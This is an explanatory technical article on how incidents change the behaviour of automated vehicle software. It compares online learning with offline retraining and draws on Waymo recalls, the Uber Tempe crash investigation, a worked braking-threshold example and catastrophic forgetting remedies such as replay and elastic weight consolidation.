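# Continuous online learning in safety-critical vehicle software: the risks of changing safety behaviour after each incident

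## How vehicle software learns after it is sold

Manufacturers can update the software in a modern car or robotaxi (a driverless taxi) over a mobile connection long after the vehicle leaves the factory, and an update can alter how the vehicle steers, brakes and yields. Much of this software now consists of machine-learning models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by an engineer. A model uses numbers called parameters, or weights, to turn camera images and other inputs into outputs such as a detected pedestrian or a braking command. Training adjusts those numbers until the outputs fit the examples.

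New parameters can reach a vehicle on the road by two routes. Online learning, which some sources call continuous learning, changes a model's parameters during operation, so the changed behaviour takes effect before anyone has reviewed it. For example, a cruise control might follow more closely after a week with an impatient driver. In offline retraining, engineers train a new model version away from the road, test it and release it as a software update. For example, a robotaxi company might gather recordings of flooded roads, train on them and install the result across its fleet a month later. Evidence about one route does not automatically hold for the other, because tests of a release cover the parameters that every vehicle will run, while a vehicle that learns online is tested only in its state on that day.

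### The terms, by way of a flooded road

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The vehicle detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo describes the event in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), published by NHTSA, the US regulator of vehicle safety. A recall is a manufacturer's formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy. Software recalls seldom require a visit to a workshop.

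An event like this is an incident, meaning a crash, near miss, traffic violation or unwanted intervention that may prompt a change to the software. Safety behaviour is what the vehicle does to avoid harm, such as braking, yielding, stopping or handing over control. Here the vehicle slowed down when it should have stopped.

Waymo's product is an automated driving system (ADS), hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within an operational design domain (ODD). The ODD is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. After the flood, Waymo narrowed its ODD to exclude conditions in which fast roads were likely to be under water. In *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European approval, Tesla classes its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, as Level 2 on the scale of the engineering body SAE. Level 2 is driver assistance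 that a person must supervise throughout, so FSD is not an ADS.

*The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) describes the scope of two safety standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning hazards that arise from insufficient specification or performance, without a component fault. The flood looks like a SOTIF problem based on Waymo's description, because the vehicle detected the water but responded to it inadequately.

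A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated version of a system is acceptably safe in stated conditions. For example, a robotaxi company might cite simulations and track tests to argue that one numbered release copes with standing water on roads up to 40 mph. Type approval is an authority's approval of a vehicle type or system before it is sold. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, reports in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that it assessed Tesla's system for more than 18 months, with over 1,000 test runs of its own, before approving it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Electrek (2026) notes that Tesla can release updates there without prior approval.

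The remaining terms describe ways a change can go wrong. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained or tested on and those it encounters in use, such as when a model trained in Arizona is first used in a northern winter. A regression is a situation that the old version handled correctly and the new version does not. For example, the new release might stop for flood water but no longer yield to a cyclist at a roundabout. One possible cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses learned performance on earlier cases when it is trained on new ones. If engineers trained the model only on flood recordings, the adjustments could overwrite the parameters it needed to detect cyclists.

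### Four ways an incident can change behaviour

Suppose a company wants its vehicles to stop at the next flood. With online learning in one vehicle, the onboard computer adjusts its own parameters after a flood incident, before any engineer sees the change, and only that vehicle behaves differently from then on.

In fleet-shared learning, each vehicle computes an adjustment from its own driving and sends it to a server, which merges the adjustments and sends the merged parameters back to every vehicle. The best-known version is federated learning. If the merged parameters go straight into use, this is fleet-wide online learning, and a bad adjustment can reach thousands of vehicles at once. It is offline retraining, with part of the computing done in the cars, if the company tests the merged model before releasing it as a numbered version.

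In offline retraining, vehicles supply recordings and the training happens in a data centre. Engineers can also change a vehicle's behaviour without training, by writing a rule by hand or changing the map to bar vehicles from a road, lower a speed or add a condition.

| Way of changing behaviour | Where the computing happens | Who reviews it before it acts | Vehicles it reaches | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
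| Online learning in one vehicle | On board | Nobody; at most, built-in limits apply | One | Possible if the vehicle keeps its earlier parameters |
| Fleet-shared learning | On board and on a server | Nobody, or automatic checks on the server | All that take part | The server sends the earlier parameters back |
| Offline retraining | In a data centre | Engineers and those who authorise the release | All that install the update | Reinstall the earlier version, old fault included |
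| Rule or map change | At the company; no training | Engineers or operations staff, sometimes within hours | From one road's traffic to the whole fleet | Delete the rule or restore the map |

According to its recall filings, Waymo applied weather-related controls and map changes to all 3,791 affected vehicles on the day of the flood, to keep them away from roads at risk. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May.

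According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), seven Waymo vehicles drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May 2026. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving the next day, but the software update took six weeks. The company's Safety Board took up the matter on 1 June, asked for more information and decided on a recall a week later. New software began to reach vehicles on 16 June, freeway trips resumed from 25 June, and by 29 June every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the update. Installation took about two of the six weeks, much as in an earlier Waymo recall, when it ran from 5 to 17 November 2025 according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

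Waymo owns all of these vehicles, which makes it easier to get an update to every one of them and to reverse it. A carmaker whose customers own the cars will usually have several software versions on the road at once. Tesla, for example, released FSD version 15 first to members of an early-access programme in November 2026 and planned the wide release for December.

### Learning, and reacting to context

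A vehicle can also behave differently from one minute to the next while its parameters stay the same. Its output can be written as *y* = *f*(*x*, *c*; *θ*), where *x* is the current sensor input, *c* is any context the system has stored, and *θ* is the set of parameters. When only *x* or *c* changes, the vehicle is reacting rather than learning, because learning changes *θ*.

When a child runs behind a parked van, a model that receives the last few seconds of tracking data can slow the vehicle even though the cameras no longer show the child. Without those seconds of data, the same model would pass the van at normal speed. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes development data, which sets the model's weights, from run-time data, which affects behaviour through, for instance, the memory cells of recurrent networks or the attention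 mechanism of transformers, two common designs for handling sequences. One can test whether a vehicle has learned or only reacted to recent data by clearing the stored context and replaying an old recording. If the output matches the original, the vehicle had only been reacting.

Test results apply to a model with a particular set of parameters. Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, changes those parameters and so redefines the model's behaviour. Ullrich and colleagues conclude that this makes all earlier proofs and validations obsolete. A fixed model's test results remain valid, provided the tests covered the kinds of context it will meet.

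That proviso becomes hard to satisfy when a fixed model reads from a growing memory of past incidents. A robotaxi might write a record after every hard stop or remote intervention, with the place, the weather, an image and a note of what went wrong. When a similar scene comes up, the software retrieves the record and passes it to the model as additional input. In March the vehicle drives through a wet underpass, but in April, with one flood on record, it stops there. Clearing the memory would restore the March behaviour, so under the definition used here the vehicle has not learned online. But whoever approved the model in March did so with the memory it had then, and the later change persists, differs from one vehicle to the next, and takes effect before anyone has reviewed it.

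The definition therefore identifies what has changed, but not whether anyone has checked it. For a system with a lasting memory, a reviewer also needs to know what can write to the memory, how long entries stay and which scenes trigger their retrieval. Memory has a practical advantage over weights, because an engineer can read and delete a single entry but can hardly ever isolate one incident's contribution to millions of weights. How widely an entry affects behaviour depends on how the software retrieves it. A record tied to map coordinates affects one place, while a record retrieved by its resemblance to the current scene may generalise much as training does, changing behaviour on roads the vehicle has never driven.

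A modest version of this is already in customers' cars. The release notes reprinted in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) describe a function that slows the car for speed cameras. The driver can cancel the slowdown by pressing the accelerator or choosing a faster speed profile. After two cancellations at the same camera, the car saves the location and does not slow there again unless the driver deletes the entry from a menu. This doesn't require new parameters. The driver's two cancellations are the only review, and the notes don't describe any check on the reason for them, so cancelling because a lorry was close behind would count the same as a considered preference. The risk is probably small because the entry applies to one spot and the owner can remove it. It would be greater if a saved entry cancelled braking for a type of obstacle.

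A map update can also change what every vehicle in a fleet does at a junction while the driving model stays fixed. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo calls its maps "a mental memory" and treats them as one more input beside the sensors. It uses an AI-driven system to keep them "continuously updated", but does not say in the post who checks a map change before vehicles use it.

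### What operators and carmakers say they do

According to their own documentation, companies respond to incidents with offline retraining and changes to rules and maps, although the wording of their publicity often suggests a different process.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes offline retraining, although it promises "continuous learning". An evaluation model called the Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's logs. Waymo then generates better alternatives to what the vehicle did and uses them as training data. It tests the result in a simulator, where the Critic checks the fixes, and deploys the new version only once its safety framework confirms the absence of unreasonable risk. A second loop trains the driving model by trial and error, entirely inside the simulator. The company's post of August 2026 describes much the same process, in which Waymo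 extracts the data, labels it, retrains the model and validates it. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) likewise opens with a system that is "constantly learning", then lists twelve acceptance criteria that Waymo applies before deploying safety-relevant updates.

These descriptions come from the company itself. The recall filings are better evidence because Waymo had to submit them to a regulator. They show that the process involved committees, a board decision and a dated release, but not how the software was changed. The construction-zone remedy improved recognition of these zones, gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards and reduced speed inside them. Engineers could have made these changes by retraining, by writing code by hand or by both.

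Waymo's quickest response is still to restrict where its vehicles drive. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that by 30 November the company had again taken its vehicles off freeways, after eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None of the incidents caused a collision or injury. The related recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and the final software remedy is still in development.

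Tesla has talked about cars that learn for longer than any other company. Elon Musk, its chief executive, told reporters in 2015 that "when one car learns something, they all learn it" (Fortune, 2015). Taken literally, this describes fleet-shared learning. But Tesla's own documents describe a neural network that the company trains on clips of driving and ships in numbered versions. The version 15 notes mention a navigation model built on route preferences from the fleet, so the cars do learn from the fleet, but through software releases. Version 14 also had a menu for drivers to tell Tesla why they had taken over. Version 15 removed it. Many annoyed owners had been pressing "Critical" every time, according to Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026).

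In June 2026 Musk also promised that FSD would "remember your parking preferences", which Electrek's *Tesla teases new FSD features* (2026) took to mean that the car would learn from past parking. The feature was released within months, and the November notes list "personalized parking history" as an aid to choosing a space. That wording fits a fixed model with a stored history at least as well as it fits a model whose parameters change.

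The clearest production case of online learning within a single vehicle comes from Hyundai Motor Group. Hyundai describes a cruise control that extracts the driver's habits from camera and radar data, distinguishes more than 10,000 patterns and regularly updates what it has learned about the driver. The company says it programmed the system to avoid learning unsafe patterns, but doesn't explain how. Kia, Hyundai's sister brand, tells owners in the manual entry *Based on driving style* that the car learns following distance, acceleration and responsiveness continuously, but only while the driver is driving. The learning is intended for comfort, but following distance is also a safety behaviour. Neither company discloses whether the weights of a network change or only a few stored control values. Either would count as parameters here, because both shape the car's behaviour behind any vehicle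 on any road.

This seems inconsistent with a UN working text, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, that describes regulated safety systems as not training in the field, though that description may not cover a comfort setting. Kia drivers can set each value by hand or switch the function off. Switching it off does not undo the learning, because the three levels stay where they were, and Kia warns that the car may still drive differently at the same displayed levels.

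## Deciding what a single incident teaches

Before engineers retrain a model, write a rule or edit a map, somebody has to decide what went wrong. Offline retraining leaves days or weeks for that decision, while online learning updates the model without it.

A pedestrian's death in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows how much there can be to learn about a single incident. A Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was using to test an experimental automated driving system struck a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. An operator was supervising from behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents without assigning blame, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

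### Preserving the data and reconstructing the event

Crash data is easily lost. Volvo's modules kept 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact, and the unit that logs Volvo's driver-assistance functions recorded nothing, because those functions switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber's system had recorded the whole trip, and investigators compared its data with Volvo's where the two overlapped. They could also identify the software version, 2018.071.3pl, which ran on all of Uber's XC90s of that model year.

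A version number identifies one set of parameters, which engineers can load and run again. A vehicle that learns online has no such number, so it has to save a copy of its parameters and any stored memory at the moment of the incident. Otherwise, the version that was running at the time will be lost if the vehicle keeps learning on the drive home.

The next step is to build a timeline, but the time given in the first report, or ticket, is often unreliable. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, studied 12 past incidents from Volvo's driverless haulage trucks. Staff often write the ticket after the truck has stopped, so the stated time can be minutes late, while the analysis requires locating the fault to within a few seconds.

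Tickets also contain reporters' theories about the cause, which can be wrong. In one case, a truck sometimes drove onto a ramp edge that it should have treated as a drop-off. The reporter had seen the truck briefly exceed its speed limit and blamed the speed control. The defect was in a switch that turned off the search for impassable ground above a set speed, so the truck did not detect the edge when it briefly went too fast. A single AI agent that read the ticket based all three of its hypotheses on the reporter's theory and missed the defect. A system of several agents that gave the theory to only one of them found the defect. But in another case, only the agent that had the reporter's theory found the right cause, so discarding such theories would also be a mistake.

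Twelve incidents from one company are a small sample, but the two engineers who judged the results disagreed even though they already knew the real fix for each case. One accepted a diagnosis in nine of the cases and the other in four. Competent people can differ on a diagnosis, so a learning rule that treats it as fact inherits any error in it.

In Tempe, radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds it repeatedly changed her classification between vehicle, bicycle and "other". Each change made the software discard her earlier positions, so it predicted either that she would stay where she was or that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

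Uber's design determined what the car did next. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. NTSB calls this "action suppression". The software did not alert the operator when suppression began. If the danger remained after that second, the software braked to its limit if this would prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres for no reason.

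The one-second suppression period ended 0.2 seconds before impact. Braking within the software's limits could not prevent the collision, so the alert sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who was streaming a video on her phone, had looked up about a second before impact. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

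The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. It accepted that briefly suppressing braking may be reasonable in a system still under development. But it found that ruling out emergency braking once a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads.

### Replaying the event with the cause altered

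A timeline shows the order of events but not which of them mattered. To find out, engineers can replay the event with one thing changed. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) automates this in simulation. In its example, a driving program comes to a complete stop in a roundabout behind a red truck. *ROCAS* first changes the surroundings and leaves the software alone. The program does not stop when the truck is removed, so the truck is the trigger. *ROCAS* then puts the truck back and changes the software's settings. The program brakes whenever a neural network puts the probability of needing to brake above 0.1, and the truck, which looks a little like a red traffic light, raises that estimate to about 0.2. Raising the threshold to 0.5 prevents the stop, but raising the maximum speed does not.

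The replay shows that the threshold mattered in the roundabout, but 0.5 may still be a poor threshold. Some real red lights may also score below 0.5, and the replayed scene contains none to test this.

Replays can mislead in other ways. *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) warns that when a simulated crash disappears after engineers swap a component, the cause may be something else that changed, such as the delay between the simulator and the driving software. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes simulations of what a car would have done if its test driver had not taken over. In such a simulation, a following car replayed exactly as recorded can end up in the same space as the simulated car, so the simulation has to model how the following driver would have reacted.

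After the Tempe crash, Volvo simulated its standard emergency braking, which had been inactive in the crash, against 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors. Uber ran its September 2018 software on the recorded scene and reported that the car would have braked more than four seconds before the original impact. That version contained six months of changes, so the result doesn't show which of them made the difference.

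The NTSB's figures allow a cruder replay by hand. If Uber had removed only the one-second delay, the operator would have heard the alert a second earlier, but the car still wouldn't have braked hard, because the collision was already unavoidable within the software's limits. If the software had also been free to brake immediately to soften the impact, the car would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. The reduction is small because the software limited how fast braking could build up, leaving little time to slow down. Raising that limit to 20 m/s³, as Uber later did, would have reduced the impact speed to the low 20s. So the suppressed braking made the crash worse, but the better chance of preventing it came earlier, in the four seconds when the software kept discarding the pedestrian's tracking history.

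### Five causes and their remedies

The replay narrows down the cause, which determines the remedy. The second and third rows of the table correspond to the insufficient specification and insufficient performance that ISO 21448 covers.

| Cause | Example | Remedy | Effect of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | A tilt monitor on a truck reports a safe angle for a short time after every restart | Repair the code or the part | The model may learn to work around a defect that is still there |
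| Missing requirement | The specification does not mention people crossing away from a crosswalk | Write the requirement, then change the design and the tests | Recognition may improve, but the software still has no instruction for the case |
| Weak model | A model takes a red truck for a red light | Retrain on varied examples of the weakness | The right remedy, unless the only new example is the incident itself |
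| Use outside the ODD | A vehicle approved for dry roads drives into snow | Make the vehicle detect the limit and stay within it | The model acts in conditions that nobody has assessed |
| Accepted residual risk | Another driver hits the vehicle while it waits at a red light | Record it, and check the rate that the safety case assumed | Behaviour that was already right may get worse |

In the tilt monitor example from Seegers and colleagues, a truck stopped unloading because it was leaning too far, then finished the job after a remote restart even though it was still leaning just as far. The fault was in a timer, so more training data would not have fixed it.

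The Tempe crash fits two of the rows. Uber's software had no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, which is a missing requirement. It also never recognised the woman as a pedestrian, which points to a weak model. A better classifier might have helped, because the software could predict such a crossing from a person's movement if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian. But retraining on the crash recording would have left in place the rule that discarded her track and the rule that delayed the brakes. Uber removed both rules and added midblock crossing to the goals that the software could assign to a pedestrian. It also put a second person back in the car and made Volvo's emergency braking available again, after moving its own radars to another frequency so that the two systems would not interfere.

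When a vehicle leaves its operational design domain (ODD), the weakness is often in how the limit is enforced. Uber's software would engage only on mapped routes, but the operator had to judge whether rain or snow ruled out a trip. Retraining makes sense here only if the company wants to widen the ODD, and the new conditions then need their own assessment.

Accepted residual risk is the class most open to abuse, because an incident placed in it can be closed without any work. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) say in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* that incidents are inevitable in open traffic, so manufacturers need a convincing argument, made before release and maintained afterwards, that the remaining risk is reasonable. On that view, an incident belongs in this class only if someone accepted the risk in writing beforehand.

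A simulation can support the label. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) restarts a failed drive no more than the vehicle's minimum reaction time before the failure and substitutes a modified planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path. If no modification avoids the failure, the case teaches little about planner design. It may still teach something about perception or speed, since a vehicle that saw further or drove more slowly might never have got into that position.

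### How much one event says about a rate

One incident can prove that a failure is possible, but it gives little information about how often the failure happens. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times when the crash occurred. One death in 50,000 passes is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from one in 9,000 to one in 2 million. A day earlier, the route's record of no pedestrian deaths was compatible with any rate up to about one in 17,000. These figures treat every pass as alike, but the software, the traffic and the time of day varied, so the real uncertainty is larger.

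Another 50,000 passes without a death after a fix would have given Uber very little evidence of whether the fix had worked. A run of similar events, such as the school bus violations by Waymo's robotaxis, is better evidence of how often a failure happens than a single incident is.

Incident records are also a skewed sample of driving. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode. Another vehicle struck the test car in 33 of them, 25 times from behind. The test car did not hit a pedestrian in any of them. Yet operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Encounters that ended harmlessly, and those where an operator braked just in time, were evidence of how the software handled these people, but a list of crashes leaves them out. Anyone who learned only from those 37 entries would have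 focused on rear-end collisions and seen no reason to worry about pedestrians.

Near misses go unrecorded because somebody has to notice and report them. Uber used to put a second person in the car to annotate unusual events. In autumn 2017 it gave that job to the person supervising the driving, who could tag an event on a tablet while the car was moving only if it took one or two touches. Automatic recording doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but it needs a definition of a near miss. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) counts a scenario as a near-crash when its measure of time to collision falls to half a second or less without contact, and as a milder risk when the measure is between one and two seconds. A recorder that saves only near-crashes will lose the milder cases, which are probably far more common.

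Hindsight then distorts how people label the recorded data, because those who know that a crash followed tend to see the warning signs as clearer than they were. Someone labelling the Tempe recording might mark "pedestrian, brake" at 5.6 seconds before impact, when radar first detected the pedestrian. The car was still in a curve then, and the NTSB judged that even an attentive driver might not have noticed her until the car left the curve, 3.9 seconds before impact. A model trained on the 5.6-second label could learn to brake for almost anything in a turning lane.

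Recordings can also make a crash look less avoidable than it was. The dashboard video shows the pedestrian only in the last two seconds, but investigators who visited at the same hour found visibility considerably better than it appears in the video. A labeller who saw only the video might have called the crash unavoidable. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond.

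One safeguard is to have labellers work only from the sensor data available at each moment, without knowing how the drive ended, and to include drives that ended well. Another is to let them record information as unknown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) has coders enter "unknown" when a crash report doesn't give the information, and counts this as a correct answer. Information is often missing about the people most at risk. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) found that crash reports have no specific classification for the movements of pedestrians and cyclists, which led its automatic method to misidentify their crashes.

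### A constructed example: a braking threshold that adjusts itself

This example uses invented numbers. A braking function gives every object a score. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 2 for real hazards and 0 for harmless objects. The function brakes when the score is above a threshold *t*, so it misses a share Φ(*t* − 2) of hazards and brakes for a share 1 − Φ(*t*) of harmless objects, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. At *t* = 1.0, both shares are 15.9%.

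Now let the function learn online from its errors. Each false brake raises the threshold by a small step, and each miss lowers it by the same step. Harmless objects are 1,000 times as common as hazards. Starting from 1.0, a thousand harmless objects and one hazard produce on average 159 steps up and 0.16 of a step down, so the threshold climbs. It stops climbing when the two kinds of error are equally frequent:

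1,000 × [1 − Φ(*t*)] = Φ(*t* − 2)

The solution is *t* ≈ 3.13. The function now brakes for fewer than one harmless object in a thousand, which passengers would find smooth, but it misses about 87% of hazards. Each step was a sensible response to a real error, so a reviewer who looked at the steps one by one would have found nothing wrong.

If a miss counts 1,000 times as much as a false brake, the threshold settles at 1.0. Someone has to choose that weight by deciding how many false brakes are as bad as one missed hazard, because it can't be learned from the incidents themselves. The 1.0 figure is also right only if the vehicle records every miss. If it records only one in ten, because the others end without contact and nobody reports them, the threshold settles near 1.75, even with the right weight.

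| What the function learns from | Threshold settles near | Hazards missed | Harmless objects braked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors, equal weight | 3.13 | 87% | 0.09% |
| All errors, a miss weighted 1,000 times | 1.0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| The same weighting, one miss in ten recorded | 1.75 | 40% | 4% |

The large weight on misses means that a single miss can change the threshold sharply. If a false brake moves the threshold by 0.001, a miss moves it by 1. One miss therefore takes it from 1.0 to 0, where the function brakes for half of all harmless objects. Smaller steps prevent such a large change, but the function then needs many more events to adapt.

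Offline retraining can lead to the same mistake. Minimising the total number of errors on this data would set the threshold at about 4.45 and miss more than 99% of hazards. The advantage of retraining offline is that engineers can measure the miss rate on a separate set of hazards before release. They can also look for a better model, since moving the threshold lowers one error rate only by raising the other. If retraining raised the average hazard score from 2 to 3, a threshold of 1.5 would bring both error rates down to 6.7%.

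Uber's engineers chose the one-second delay themselves, so the Tempe crash is not evidence about online learning. But they faced the same imbalance between false alarms, which they expected to be frequent, and missed hazards, which were rare. After Uber removed the delay in stages, it reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

### Johansson and Koopman's case for field feedback

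Although incidents can easily mislead, Johansson and Koopman (2022), in *Continuous Learning Approach to Safety Engineering*, argue for using more field data. Current safety standards prescribe engineering practices, but in their view the link between those practices and actual safety is too weak. Some practices might be unnecessary, and others might be missing. They propose starting with an "initially safe deployment" and using feedback from the road to learn which practices work, tracing the connection from the safety case through the engineering practices to the outcomes. They want future standards, including ISO 26262, to adopt this approach. The "continuous learning" in their title is a way of doing safety engineering and does not require a vehicle to change its own parameters.

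The Tempe crash supports the case for learning from field experience in one respect. Uber trained its vehicle operators to expect people to cross away from crosswalks, but its software had no requirement to account for this. A process that compared field experience with the assumptions in the safety case could have exposed the gap before anyone died.

An old objection to learning from accidents is that the accidents have to happen first. According to DNV's *Safety assurance of complex systems Part 2*, engineers concluded in the 1940s that "fly-fix-fly", the practice of flying an aircraft and fixing whatever caused a crash, was not viable because accidents cost too much. Johansson and Koopman's condition that the deployment be safe at the start partly answers this objection.

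In the threshold example, that condition isn't enough. The function's threshold starts at 1.0, which we can suppose was acceptable under its safety case, and equal weighting still raises it to 3.13. The other half of the proposal, tracing outcomes back to the safety case, works better. If the safety case includes a claim that the function misses no more than 16% of hazards, a team that measures 87% on the road will know that something has gone wrong.

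But if only one miss in ten enters the record, the team will measure 8.7% and conclude that the function is doing better than promised. Loba and colleagues describe a similar problem in safety cases, where a team that collects evidence first tends to build its argument around whatever evidence it has. Johansson and Koopman's approach therefore needs a count of hazards that doesn't come from the incident log. A company could get one by having people review randomly chosen stretches of ordinary driving, including the many with no reported incidents.

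## How training on a new incident can damage older behaviour

Training on a new incident can make a vehicle worse, even if engineers diagnosed the incident correctly and labelled its recording well. A neural network uses the same weights for many situations, so training only on a new situation can change weights that the earlier ones depend on. The resulting loss of older behaviour is called catastrophic forgetting. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) cites descriptions of the effect going back to 1989.

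### A plastic bag and a pedestrian

An invented braking model with two parameters can show the effect. Each object has two features, where *x*₁ is 1 for anything in the lane and *x*₂ is 1 for anything that moves like a person. The vehicle brakes when the score *w*·*x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is 0.6 or above. With *w* = (0.7, 0.3), a pedestrian, *x* = (1, 1), scores 1.0 and a plastic bag, *x* = (1, 0), scores 0.7, so the vehicle brakes for both.

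Suppose that braking for a bag nearly causes a rear-end collision, so engineers train the model to give the bag a score of 0. Training needs a measure of error, called the loss, which here is ½(score − target)². It then computes the gradient, which shows how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased. For the bag, the gradient is (score − target) × *x* = 0.7 × (1, 0) = (0.7, 0). A training step multiplies the gradient by a step size and subtracts the result from the parameters. With a step size of 1:

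(0.7, 0.3) − (0.7, 0) = (0, 0.3)

The bag now scores 0, as the engineers wanted. But although the calculation did not include the pedestrian, the pedestrian now scores 0.3, so the vehicle no longer brakes for them.

In a model like this one, the damage to an old case follows a simple rule:

change in old score = −(step size) × (new score − new target) × (*x*new · *x*old)

The last factor measures how much the two cases overlap. The bag and the pedestrian share the first feature, so the factor is 1 and the pedestrian's score falls by the same 0.7 as the bag's. An object with only the second feature, *x* = (0, 1), would keep its score of 0.3. For small steps, a deep network approximately follows the same rule, but the factor measures the overlap between the two cases' gradients instead of their features. That overlap changes as the network trains, so it is hard to predict which old cases will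 be harmed by training on a new one.

The model can fit both cases. Training on them together can reach *w* = (0, 1), which gives an output of 0 for the bag and 1 for the pedestrian.

Smaller steps delay the damage. A half-size step on the bag gives *w* = (0.35, 0.3). The bag then scores 0.35 and the pedestrian 0.65, so the vehicle treats both correctly. A second half-size step lowers the pedestrian's score to 0.475, and the vehicle no longer treats the pedestrian correctly. Stopping after the first step would have prevented this, but the engineers could only know to stop there by checking the pedestrian's score.

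### Replaying old cases

Replay mixes stored examples of earlier situations into the new training. Suppose the engineers train on the bag and the pedestrian together in half-size steps. The first step is the same as before, because the pedestrian's score starts at its target of 1 and contributes no gradient. That step lowers the score to 0.65, so the pedestrian contributes a gradient to the second step, which gives *w* = (0.35, 0.475) and raises the pedestrian's score to 0.825. Further steps approach (0, 1), and the pedestrian's score never falls below 0.65.

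Replay, which mixes stored older examples into new training, repairs damage as it appears, but only for stored cases and ones that closely resemble them. If the store contains no examples of cyclists, replay won't restore a cyclist's score after new training lowers it.

Replay also requires storage and computing. Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered it impractical for large numbers of tasks, because the stored data grows in proportion to their number. The extra computing can be modest, though. *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) updated driving models on one group of scenes after another and kept 512 samples from each finished group, which meant processing 19% more samples in training. A company that retrains offline can keep all its old data.

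Memory is more limited on board a vehicle. *Latent Replay Detection* (2026) compares ways of teaching new object classes to a detector on a microcontroller, which is a much smaller computer than a car would use for driving. Plain fine-tuning produced 85.3% forgetting. Two replay methods reduced this to 54.2% and 48.6%, but both needed more memory than the chip had.

### Penalising changes to important parameters

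Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, works without stored examples. It adds a penalty to the loss for moving parameters that mattered to the old task:

*L*(θ) = *L*ᴮ(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) *F*ᵢ (θᵢ − θᴬᵢ)²

*L*ᴮ is the loss on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of parameter *i*, and θᴬᵢ is its value after the old task. *F*ᵢ, taken from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, estimates how much the old task depends on that parameter. Near a minimum, the matrix describes how sharply the old loss rises when parameters move. The number λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The penalty pulls each parameter towards its old value, more strongly where the parameter is more important to the old task.

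In the bag example, the old task is the pedestrian, and both parameters have an importance of 1. Minimising the loss leaves *w*₂ at 0.3 and sets *w*₁ to 0.7λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the bag scores 0.35 and the pedestrian 0.65, so the vehicle responds correctly to both. With λ = 0.5, the pedestrian's score drops to 0.53 and the vehicle fails to brake. With λ = 10, the bag still scores 0.64, so the training has not fixed the incident. Any λ from 0.75 to just under 6 works, but the engineers would need to test old and new cases to find that range.

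EWC cannot reach (0, 1) in this example because it treats each parameter separately. It penalises lowering *w*₁ even when raising *w*₂ by the same amount would leave the pedestrian's score unchanged. The full Fisher matrix would capture this because it has an entry for every pair of parameters, but for a small driving planner with two million parameters it would have about four trillion entries.

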